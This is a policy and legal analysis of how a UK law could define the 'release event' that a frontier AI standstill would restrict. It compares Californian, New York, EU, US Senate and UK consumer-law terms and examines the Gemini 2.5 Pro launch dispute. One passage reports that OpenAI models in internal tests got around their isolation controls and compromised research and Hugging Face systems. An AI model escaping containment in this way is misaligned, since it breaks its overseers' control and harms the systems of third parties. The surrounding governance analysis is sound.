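# Defining the release event that a UK frontier AI standstill would restrict

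## What a standstill would do and how a model reaches its users

A standstill is a legal order that forbids an AI developer from doing a named act with a new model for a set period, while officials test the model or decide what should happen to it. The Procurement Act 2023 already imposes a similar pause on British public buyers, who must generally wait at least eight working days between announcing a winning bidder and signing the contract, so that the losers can object. An AI standstill would apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. It would give the state a chance to check these models for dangerous abilities before the public gets access to them. A standstill is milder than a ban because it expires, and it comes earlier than a shutdown power, which acts on a system that is already running.

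There is only partial agreement on what the officials would be looking for. Rough (2026) reports in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government uses "AI safety" to mean preventing and mitigating harms from AI, accidental or deliberate, and that people in the field still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. An order has to state what the developer may not do, which is a narrower question. The forbidden act, or release event, could be launching the model publicly, supplying it privately to a few customers, posting a file, or using the model inside the company's own offices.

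### What the order would apply to

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets these weights over weeks or months of computation. The model predicts a piece of text, and the software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this process many times. The finished weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who has those files and enough suitable chips can run or alter the model without asking the developer.

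Most customers use a model through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can refuse further requests.

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A long run produces many checkpoints, so "the model" is in practice a family of files from which the developer picks one to offer. Training an existing model further produces a fine-tune, usually with far less computing power than the original training needed. A legal software company might fine-tune a model on contracts, and someone with malicious intent might fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests. Rewriting the system prompt takes minutes and can also change a model's behaviour, without any further training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language,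 that the model receives before the user's input.

Safeguards are measures meant to prevent harmful use. Refusal training is built into the model's weights. Filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and customer identity checks are separate from the weights, and a developer can relax these for one customer while keeping them for the rest.

This makes it hard to specify what the order covers. A tester who asks whether a model will help to make a nerve agent is testing the weights, the system prompt and the safeguards together. Removing a filter may change the answer without changing the weights file. An order that identifies the model by its file would miss that change. On a strict reading, it would also stop applying once the developer had trained the model for one more hour, because the file would be different.

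### From training to use

While a developer is training a new model, a limited number of engineers and researchers can access it, on machines the company controls. The developer can undo the training by deleting the files, unless someone has stolen a copy, because it cannot get that copy back.

The company may start using the model well before any launch. Staff use a promising checkpoint to write code and run experiments, and automated agents built on it may run on the company's systems day and night. This is internal deployment, which goes beyond testing the model. Access now extends to employees across the company and, in a sense, to whatever the agents can connect to. The company can withdraw the model quickly, but the code it wrote and the next model it helped to build are harder to withdraw.

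Even internal testing can affect outsiders, without any customer having access to the model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which the company's models, running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

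Outside testers usually get access next. These are government scientists, specialist firms and academics under contract. They may ask for the safeguards to be turned off to learn what the weights can do by themselves. The developer can close their accounts afterwards, but the testers keep what they have learned, since the purpose of the testing is to gain that knowledge.

Selected customers get the model next, in what the industry calls staged access. A bank or a security company, for example, gets it weeks before its rivals do. There may be ten such customers or ten thousand, and no technical threshold determines when there are too many to call them "selected". One change to a list of accounts ends their access, though it may breach a contract.

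A public preview opens the model to anyone who signs up, with a warning that it may change or be withdrawn. General availability, the ordinary commercial launch, drops the warning and often adds promises about reliability and notice before withdrawal. For somebody seeking help with a weapon, the two are much the same. The developer can switch off either one, but a model is harder to withdraw after general availability because thousands of businesses may depend on it and would object to a government that ordered the withdrawal.

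Product integration puts the model inside a product such as a search engine, an office suite or a customer-service tool. People may use the model without knowing its name, and an existing product can switch to a new model overnight without a launch. A downstream company often builds the product. OpenAI distinguishes "inference providers", the services that host and run models, from "deployers", the organisations that serve models or applications to end users. A single model can pass through a developer, a host and several deployers before it reaches a user. If the developer runs the API, it can still cut off access, but every company downstream then needs a replacement.

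Open-weight publication is the step that cannot be reversed. Anyone can download the files, and taking them off one website does not remove the copies people have already made. The files do not include the outer safeguards, and a modest amount of fine-tuning can undo much of the refusal training.

In practice, developers skip some of these steps or take them in a different order. Some publish weights on launch day, some never do, and a company may keep a model for its own staff indefinitely. Until the developer publishes the weights, it can shut off access to the model. This stops future use, but people keep the answers they have already received, the software they have written with them and any other models they have trained on them.

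### What UK law allows now

In January 2026 an MP asked the technology secretary what the government could do to delay or prohibit the public release of a frontier model. The MP specified a model that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, had assessed as posing a serious risk of helping users develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Few scenarios would make a stronger case for a standstill. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, replied on 14 January.

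Narayan cited no power to do either thing in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that the government believes in regulating AI "at the point of use", and that laws for particular sectors give powers where there are serious risks. His examples were the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public sector work, and a range of legislation that protects against high-risk chemical and biological incidents. Neither would delay a launch. A supplier that loses its public contracts can still sell to everyone else, and laws about chemical and biological incidents apply to the person who misuses the model's help, not to the company that put the model on sale. In a second *Artificial Intelligence* answer (2026) on the same day, Narayan listed data protection, competition, equality and online safety law as rules that already apply to AI. Regulators can do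 a good deal under those laws and might occasionally force a service offline. However, they would be acting on a breach of data protection or online safety duties, and a model can be dangerous without any such breach.

The question asked about exactly this power, and a minister who had it would have had every reason to mention it. Its omission from a short written answer therefore suggests, but does not prove, that no such power exists in statute. The "point of use" principle is also in tension with a standstill, because it applies the law only once somebody uses a model for something, while a standstill would take effect before then.

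The UK has no power to compel AI developers, so it relies on AISI's good relations with them. This arrangement goes back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. According to Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, the summit produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported in 2024 that the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had been unable to get access to some developers' models for testing before deployment. Clark wanted the next government to name publicly any developer that withheld its models, according to Wired-Gov's *Parliamentary Committees and Public Enquiries*.

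Access has improved since. In May 2026 the government told the Commons that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including with Anthropic over its Mythos model, according to a transcript on the parliamentary site Westminster Brief. By October AISI had more than 100 technical specialists, and Narayan told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that they were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said this followed weeks of work by ministers with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. If the UK had a legal right to test models, ministers would not have needed to negotiate for access at Dumfries House and the UN General Assembly. Even when developers allow testing, they are not obliged to wait for the results.

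### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The nearest thing to new law is a government bill on the security of essential services and the computer systems behind them. According to UK Parliament's page on the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), it was introduced in November 2025 and passed from the Commons to the Lords in June 2026. Most of it has little to do with frontier models. For instance, it would require data centre operators and certain digital and managed service providers to first report a serious incident within 24 hours and give a fuller report within 72.

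MPs and peers have tried to add emergency powers over AI to the Bill. In the Commons, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets it out as a last-resort power for the Secretary of State to shut down data centres or AI systems in emergencies, including autonomous cyber-attacks and systems that escape human oversight. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported that in September 2026 peers were again calling for emergency powers such as an "AI kill switch", which suggests that the Bill still lacked one. A kill switch would be a poor substitute for a standstill because it could be used only in an emergency, by which time the model is already in use. If the weights are public, there may be no single place to switch the model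 off.

Narayan said in a statement on 12 October that ministers were considering how the Bill could better address AI cyber risks and loss of control, for instance by having near misses identified and reported. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents occur and stop them happening again, and secondary legislation and consultation will follow.

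Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more widely. In this reading, the government would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The summary includes no power to hold a model back, although Smith objects to the clause and to the speed of its passage, and so would have had good reason to list a veto over releases first.

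So the clause looks like a power to gather information. That is useful, but compulsory testing delays a release only if another rule makes the developer wait for the result. Otherwise a company could submit its model for testing, launch it the next day and still comply. The clause's timing is also wrong for a standstill. In Smith's example, a developer comes within the Bill because an energy company or data centre uses its model, which makes the developer a critical supplier. This route covers a company whose model is already in service. It might cover the same company's next model before launch, but a newcomer with no such customers would be free to release.

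Part 4 of the Bill, mentioned in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026), contains a stronger power, which lets ministers direct regulated bodies on national security grounds. If an AI developer became a regulated body, a minister might try to use a direction to stop a launch. This use of the power is arguable but open to challenge, because the developer's lawyers would say that Parliament meant it for the security of networks and essential services. Legislating specifically for a standstill would be better.

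The Bill is also not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to examine the Commons' changes. The article covers incident notification and omits the AI clause, so a drafter who wants to build on that clause should work from the final text agreed by both Houses.

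### The committee's request for a power to stop

On 18 November 2026 a cross-party committee of MPs said outright that the powers were missing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), printed as HC 689, finds that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lists ten gaps. Five of them concern the path a model takes to its users:

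- no statutory power for the state to get access to models;
- too little control over internal deployment, training and containment;
- no requirement for safety evidence before release;
- no power to restrict or halt deployment;
- too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, a gap that bears most on open-weight models.

The rest are definitions of acceptable harm, independent checks on companies' safety claims, incident reporting, liability, and protection for whistleblowers. The committee makes recommendations on all ten, under chapter headings that include "Power to stop". It does not expect any one law to be enough, and proposes targeted legislation alongside a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

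The committee admires AISI but says bluntly that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor action "when public and company safety assessments differ". A standstill exists for that last case. A developer that agrees with AISI that a model is dangerous will probably hold it back without being asked, but if they disagree, the developer currently decides whether to release it.

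A select committee cannot make law, and the government can reject its recommendations. The committee also concedes that companies based in the United States and China, outside UK jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Still, HC 689 is the most direct parliamentary request so far for the power missing from Narayan's January answer, although its wording needs much more drafting. The committee wants evidence before "release" and a power to halt "deployment". It also writes of "internal pre-release deployment", so by its own usage a company can deploy a model before releasing it. A duty that begins at release and a power that begins at deployment would therefore start on different days, perhaps months apart.

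### Too narrow or too wide

A narrow order might read, for example, "The developer must not make the model available to the public." A developer could claim to follow the letter of this order in several ways. It could sign up five thousand selected customers under contract and argue that none of them is "the public". It could put the model inside an existing product and say that it had made available only an improved assistant. It could release a later checkpoint under another name. Or it could keep the model in-house and sell the work it produces. Some of these arguments would fail in court, but a standstill might last only weeks, and the developer would need its argument to hold up only for that long.

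A wide definition might read: "The developer must not use the model, or give any person access to it or to any version of it." This closes most of the loopholes, but it also stops engineers from loading last night's checkpoint to see whether it works, or training the model to refuse a request that it ought to refuse. If "any version" includes fine-tunes of an earlier model in the same family, a hospital's suppliers may be unable to correct a fault in a tool they have sold for a year. British users would also lose out. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that 7% of model releases were late or missing in the UK compared with the US, against 11% in the EU. Those delays arose without a UK standstill, and an order that froze routine work would presumably add to them. The order would also defeat its own purpose, because the developer could not give AISI access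 to test the model without breaching it.

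## Existing legal words for release and what each one covers

A drafter who wants something between those two extremes can borrow an existing legal term. Legislators in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have all chosen words for a model's release, and British consumer law has its own word, used when officials want to hold goods back. In most of the American definitions, the named act is the deadline for publishing a report or giving officials access to the model. A loose definition does limited harm there, because publishing a report a month early is almost no burden to a developer. Under a standstill, a loose definition could be worth a month's sales, so the developer's lawyers will look much harder for a way round the restriction.

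### "Deploy" in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, regulates developers that "deploy" a frontier model. The Act's text, as reproduced in the legal database Counsel Stack, defines deploying a model as making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software".

Making a model available to one outside customer, paying or not, is enough to meet this definition, so a developer could not avoid it by describing a release as limited to "selected" customers. "Copying" and "modification" cover downloaded weights, and "use" covers API access. Staff are not third parties, so the definition excludes internal use, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the safety framework required by the Act must assess the risks of internal use. It is less clear whether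 a sister company counts as a third party, because the Act defines "affiliate" but not "third party". A developer could argue, for example, that a subsidiary selling office software is not a third party.

The one exception is that a developer does not deploy a model by giving it to an outsider "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Some such exception is necessary, because giving a model to an outside laboratory for testing would otherwise trigger the duty. But this one is too generous for a standstill. A bank that tries a model free for two months before deciding whether to buy it is, on an ordinary reading, evaluating it. The definition does not specify whether the developer's purpose or the customer's counts, and "primary" allows plenty of ordinary work alongside the evaluation. Misapplying the exception in California would probably result in a late report,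 but under a UK standstill it would probably allow a commercial launch disguised as a test programme.

SB 53 also uses the word "release" without defining it. According to DLA Piper (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys any new or substantially modified frontier model, and the report must include the model's release date. If a developer sold access to ten banks in March and opened the model to everyone in June, it would have deployed the model in March but would probably give June as the release date.

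New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendment aligned the Act with California's, including its definition of catastrophic risk. The word "deploy" in the New York Act is best read in the Californian sense too. The insurance publisher IRMI reports that the Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, and listing operation separately would add little if running a model already counted as deploying it.

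Companies that only host, license or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers under the amended Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This exclusion leaves little uncovered, because the original developer has normally already deployed the model by supplying it to them. Illinois also has a frontier law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which fall short of a power to hold a model back.

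The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), copies California's definition almost word for word. It treats internal use as a separate decision, with the developer reviewing whether to "deploy" a model and whether to "internally utilize" it.

Outside the statutes, people use "deploy" more broadly, to include a company's internal use of a model. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders calling for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The British select committee's phrase "internal pre-release deployment" also includes internal use. A judge could therefore read an undefined "deploy" in a UK order as including or excluding internal use, so Parliament would have to define the word.

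### The three EU terms

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines three related terms, which come from older EU law on products such as toys and machinery. "Making available on the market" means supplying a model or system "for distribution or use on the Union market" in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". "Placing on the market" is the first such supply. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system "for first use directly to the deployer or for own use" in the EU, for its intended purpose.

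The Act's wording on payment covers free apps and unpaid trials, provided the developer is acting commercially, as a frontier company nearly always is. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front, mention APIs and direct downloads among the ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market. Supplying a model only to selected customers also counts, because the supply does not have to be open to the public. The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, which gives a developer some room to describe early customers as testers. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so it would not apply to a bank that let the model answer its own account holders. A developer's internal use is less clear, because the recitals treat some of it as placing the model on the market and some of it not.

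"Putting into service" is a poor choice for a standstill. It applies only to systems, so it would not cover a file of weights on a download page. It might also not cover a consumer chatbot, because the EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. It would cover an assistant that a company built for its own staff. A drafter borrowing from both EU and Californian law would also find "deploy" used differently in each. In the EU the deployer is the person or organisation using the system, while in California the developer deploys it.

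### "Release" in the US Senate

On 29 September 2026 Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill that would make frontier developers give a new AI Safety Board access to their models at least 45 days before release. The board would sit within the Commerce Department and set enforceable technical standards. Warner needed unanimous consent, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority.

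The access deadline also creates a 45-day waiting period, so a developer that hands over its model on 1 March cannot lawfully release it before 15 April. The deadline does not by itself give the board a veto. After the 45 days, the developer could release the model despite the testers' worries, unless it breached one of the board's standards.

The word "release" has no settled legal meaning. Launching a public API or posting the weights is plainly a release, but it is unclear whether giving ten banks private access is one. Industry usage doesn't settle this, because developers speak of both "limited releases" and "general releases". If private access counts, the developer must hand over the model 45 days before the banks can use it. Otherwise, the developer can earn money from the model throughout the waiting period.

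Warner's earlier bill, from July, uses "release" in several places but not in its main duty. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) requires a provider to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before it "introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" a frontier model. The bill does not define that phrase, though American food and drug law has long used similar words. Its headings refer to "public release", its registry is for models "available to the public", and its passage on testing by infrastructure companies refers to "public release or distribution". A developer supplying a few chosen customers could cite the headings to argue that the duty does not apply. The government could answer that the duty itself does not mention the public.

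The July bill would not make the developer wait for the agency to finish its tests either, and it has no rule for tests that overrun the 21 days, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out. A third proposal, which Cruz is negotiating with Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, is much closer to a standstill. It would let the government block the release of certain models judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. No text was public when Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described it in mid-September.

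### British suspension notices

Section 14 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* lets an enforcement authority, usually a council's trading standards department, serve a suspension notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that goods breach a safety provision. For up to six months, the recipient needs the authority's consent before "supplying the goods, offering to supply them, agreeing to supply them" or displaying them for supply. Ignoring the notice is a crime punishable by up to six months in prison.

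Much of this would suit an AI hold. The notice must identify the goods and give the authority's grounds, and the recipient can appeal. The authority can attach conditions to its consent, so an official with a similar power over AI could keep a model off the open market while letting a named hospital continue to use it. The authority can serve a second notice on the same person for the same goods only if a prosecution or forfeiture case is pending when the first notice ends.

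The compensation rule would be harder to carry over. If the goods turn out to comply and the recipient was not at fault, the authority must pay for the loss the notice caused. That bill is manageable for a container of toys, but for a frontier model held for six months it could exceed the authority's annual budget.

Section 14 also applies earlier than the other definitions, because it forbids offers and agreements. A developer under an equivalent AI order could not sign up customers for the day the hold ended. This ban seems unnecessary, since a signed contract does not give anyone a dangerous answer. The best argument for the ban is that customers who had already signed would press officials to lift the hold on time, but officials should be able to withstand that pressure.

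Section 46 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987* defines supply to include selling, hiring out or lending goods, exchanging them for something other than money, and giving them away as prizes or gifts. If a frontier model were goods, an unpaid trial would look like a loan and a free download like a gift.

But a hosted model is almost certainly not goods. The Act's definition of goods mentions substances, growing crops, ships, aircraft and vehicles, but not software. In *St Albans v ICL*, a 1996 Court of Appeal case, Sir Iain Glidewell considered a disk carrying a program to be goods, but not the program itself. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 later made "digital content" a separate category and defined goods as tangible moveable items. API customers do not even receive a copy of the program. Section 14 also lets an authority require information about the goods' "whereabouts", which makes little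 sense for weights held in several data centres at once. Downloadable weights come closer to being goods because the recipient gets a copy, but that copy is still not tangible.

The grounds for a notice are a second obstacle, because an authority must suspect a breach of a safety provision and the UK has no such provision for frontier models. Officials would often want a standstill because they did not yet know whether a model was dangerous. Ministers can also issue prohibition notices under section 13, which stop a company supplying a product without the Secretary of State's consent, but this is also a power over goods.

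Parliament could declare that a model counts as goods, but the courts would still have to decide whether an API customer is hiring something that it never possesses. Section 46 contains a better precedent in its rule for gas and water, where supply includes providing the service that makes them available for use. An API is much more like a water main than a shop. vLex's *The General Product Safety Regulations 2005* (2005) likewise extends supply to making a product available to consumers in the course of a service. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Antrobus, Atkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Regulations have their own suspension notices, which prevent the recipient from placing the product on the market as well as from supplying it.

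### Six acts compared

The table applies the main definitions to six things a commercial developer might do. "Doubt" means a competent lawyer could argue either side. The entries for the 45-day bill use the ordinary meaning of "release".

| Legal words | Public API | Free app | Unpaid trial | Selected customers | Downloadable weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deploy" (California, and New York as amended): available to a third party | Covered | Covered | Doubt | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
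| "Placing on the market" (EU): first supply only | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Doubt |
| "Making available on the market" (EU): any commercial supply, paid or free | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Doubt |
| "Putting into service" (EU): first use of a system, or own use | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Doubt | Excluded | Covered |
| "Introduces into interstate or foreign commerce" (July Senate bill) | Covered | Covered | Doubt | Doubt | Covered | Doubt |
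| "Release" (45-day Senate bill) | Covered | Covered | Doubt | Doubt | Covered | Excluded |
| "Supply" of goods (UK, 1987 Act) | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Doubt | Excluded |

"Making available" is the clearest term for acts that reach people outside the company. California's "deploy" would be nearly as clear if its exception for evaluation were narrower. The two Senate triggers are weakest on trials and access for selected customers, the routes a developer under a hold would be most likely to try. It is unclear whether the July bill covers internal use, because American courts read "commerce" very broadly and a company's own AI agents may run in data centres across several states.

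### First supply or every supply

Placing on the market happens once, while making available can happen repeatedly. The difference matters mainly when an order arrives after launch.

Suppose a developer opens a model to the public through an API on 1 March, and on 20 March AISI finds that it gives real help with a nerve agent. An order not to place the model on the market would achieve nothing, because that term covers only the first supply, which has already happened, and the developer could keep signing up customers. Before launch, a developer who expected an order could also sell access to one friendly company and then argue, when the order came, that the first supply was over.

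An order not to make the model available would at least stop new customers from joining, but its effect on existing customers is less clear. An API provider might supply the model once, when the account opens, or again with each answer. Under section 46 of the 1987 Act, continuing or renewing a hire or loan of goods does not count as a further supply to the person who already has them. This rule makes sense for hired equipment, but if applied to API subscriptions, it would let everyone who had joined by 20 March keep the model throughout the hold.

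"Deploy" has the same ambiguity, since making a model available could mean opening access or keeping it open. SB 53 uses the word to set the date for a report on each new or substantially modified model, which suggests a single event. A UK drafter would need to specify which meaning applies, though California did not.

The July U.S. Senate bill uses different words for the duty and the penalty. The duty applies to introducing the model into commerce, while the fine is at least $100,000 for each day the model remains available. A provider that breaches the duty has seven days to remedy this by withdrawing the model and giving the agency access. The mechanism is sound, but the minimum fine is small for a frontier company, at $36.5 million for a full year. The EU AI Act is more direct, as Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict the making available of a general-purpose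 model, or withdraw or recall it.

There has already been one hold after launch. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone worldwide within hours, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). The phrase "suspend access" clearly covered existing customers, as well as people inside the company. Because the order took effect immediately, customers had almost no time to find a replacement.

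That disruption is the best reason for a drafter to prefer a first-supply rule. Businesses could build on a model without fearing that an official would later withdraw it. But testing often continues after launch, and some dangers appear only once many people use a model. If Parliament limits the standstill to first supply, it will have to create another power for those cases. It would be simpler to forbid the developer to make the model available "or continue to make it available", and to let officials give customers time to switch when the danger is not too urgent.

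### The model or the system

An order must also specify whether the developer has to hold back the model or a system. A system is what the user interacts with, which includes the model, its system prompt, filters, interface and any tools it can operate. SB 53 applies to models. An older Californian disclosure law, summarised in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, applies when a developer makes a generative AI "system or service" publicly available. Warner's July bill defines a frontier model to include a system that combines several models. That would help where models are dangerous together but none would worry a tester on its own.

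Suppose the developer in the earlier example offers its model through a chatbot and a coding assistant as well as the API. An order against the chatbot would leave the other two running. The developer could also put the same weights into a new app, or publish them, and still comply. An order against the model would shut down all three, along with every product that downstream companies had built on it. Those might include a pharmacy's label checker that doesn't let users type questions, so nobody could use it to ask about nerve agents.

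Sometimes the fault is in the system. If a model becomes dangerous only because the developer has loosened a filter in one product, restoring the filter is a better remedy than stopping everything else. But officials may not know on the first day whether the problem is confined to one product, and the developer has a strong incentive to say that it is.

It is safer to start by holding the model and any system through which people can reach it, and then to release particular systems by consent, as section 14 allows for goods. The June order on Anthropic developed similarly. On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiation, Mythos 5 went back to a defined set of trusted partners. Consent would have to come quickly to help the pharmacy, so the body granting it would need enough staff to consider many requests at once.

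The core of an order might read: "While this order is in force, the developer must not make the model available, or continue to make it available, to any other person, whether alone or as part of a system or service, except with the consent of the Secretary of State. Consent may be subject to conditions."

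## Public launches, preview versions and products built on the model

An ordinary public launch clearly falls within that wording. The developer changes a setting so that outside accounts can send requests to the model through an API or an app. Its servers log the first request, so officials can prove the launch date. Developers often launch in steps, opening a website for programmers first and the phone app some days later, and a hold is of little use unless it applies from the first step. Disputes arise when the developer calls the launch an experiment, or when people use the model through a product with a different name.

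### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 with "Experimental" at the end of its name. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced that it was available that day in Google AI Studio, a website where programmers try out models, and to paying subscribers in the Gemini app. The subscription cost $19.99 a month. On 29 March Google opened the model to the app's free users, according to Tech Newsday's *Google Rolls Out Latest “Most Intelligent” AI To All Users* (2025). TIME puts the number of free users in the hundreds of millions.

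Google published a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it tested a model, on 16 April, 22 days after the 25 March launch. The card had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version, which reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. Months later, Google told TIME that AISI had received the model only after its release. If AISI had found a danger at that stage, it could only have asked Google to withdraw the model from the public.

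On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained why the model card was missing. She said that the model was an "experimental" release, that Google had already run safety tests on it, and that the card would come with the production launch. She described experimental rollouts as limited releases that let the company collect feedback and improve the model, but every free user of the app already had access to this one.

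At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain what part governments play in the testing. On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the pledge. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, lists 63 signatories from Westminster and the devolved legislatures, though press reports gave 60. The signatories called the release "a troubling breach of trust" and said the label was no excuse, because a system that anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense".

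Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The company told Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that its models go through rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google was accurate about who had tested the model, but it left out that AISI did so after the launch.

The text of the pledge supports the parliamentarians' complaint about disclosure better than their complaint about testing. Google said it had tested the model itself before release, and the words "as appropriate" let a company decide that outside testing can wait. Even the campaigners' background paper, PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, alleges a breach only of the "spirit" of the testing promise. It alleges an explicit breach of the promise to explain the role of governments, because Google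 had not answered when *Fortune* magazine asked in April whether AISI was involved.

Doshi's explanation is more useful to a drafter than the verdict on the pledge. The pledge depended on the word "deploying", which nobody had defined. Google treated the duty to publish as starting at a later stage, which it would choose itself. Fortune reports that the company also tied its fuller technical report to the "final version" of the model. If a statutory hold had the same gap, a developer could make a model available to the whole country and argue that the hold did not yet apply.

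### Who can use the model

Google also defines its own labels, and it has changed the definitions. On a developer page from before the Gemini 2.5 launch, Google described its experimental models as "available for all users". It listed them under "Preview", which then meant that customers should not use them for production, that is, to run a live service. Under the naming scheme that Google dates to September 2025, a preview model "may be used for production" and typically has billing switched on.

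A preview can also last a long time. Google was still offering an upgraded Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview more than two months after the March launch, with the stable version a couple of weeks away. Google's 2026 list of models shows Gemini 3 Pro Preview as shut down and includes no stable Gemini 3 Pro, so a leading model can apparently be launched and retired without leaving preview. An order that took effect at "general availability" might never have applied to that model.

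The better test is who can use the model. The parliamentarians asked Google to adopt a similar test, under which a model counts as deployed once it is publicly accessible. Their version should specify that a model is open to the public if any ordinary person can meet the conditions for using it, such as creating an account, paying a fee, proving their age or accepting the terms. For example, in the first days of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 25 to 29 March, only subscribers could choose the model in the app, but anyone could subscribe for $19.99. Access is limited only if the developer picks the users individually. A waiting list that admits everyone in the order they joined therefore counts as a gradual public launch.

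The core order forbids supply to "any other person", so the distinction between public and limited access matters only where officials allow an exception for testers or chosen customers. Those exceptions need the distinction because, without it, a developer permitted to run a limited preview could give the model to a few million "early users".

Companies learn things from wide use that their own testers miss, so it is reasonable to object that treating every preview as a release event would delay that learning. But the developer does not need the whole public for it. Later that spring, Google planned to launch Deep Think, a more powerful mode of the same model, in a different order, which is roughly the one a hold would require. Google's post *Gemini 2.5* explains that the company was taking extra time for safety evaluations and would give Deep Think to trusted testers for feedback "before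 making it widely available".

Labels are useful when a hold comes after launch, because they indicate how much warning customers can fairly expect. Google promises at least two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview model, and on the older page it reserved the right to swap an experimental one without notice. If the danger allowed, officials who suspended a preview could give its customers the same two weeks, leaving them no worse off than under Google's own policy. A business using a stable version has a stronger claim to a longer transition.

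A developer can also use a label to deny that a model is a frontier model. Nolan reports that in 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 on the ground that it was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. An order that names the model avoids this argument, but a general duty that applies to all frontier models would need a threshold that the developer cannot set for itself.

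### The developer's own products

Large developers have products ready to use each new model. Google used Gemini 2.0 to run AI Mode, a feature of its search engine, according to Engadget's *Google releases Gemini 2.5 AI model for complex thinking*. By 2026, Google was announcing personal agents, code generators and search tools together, with much of this running on Gemini 3.5, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026).

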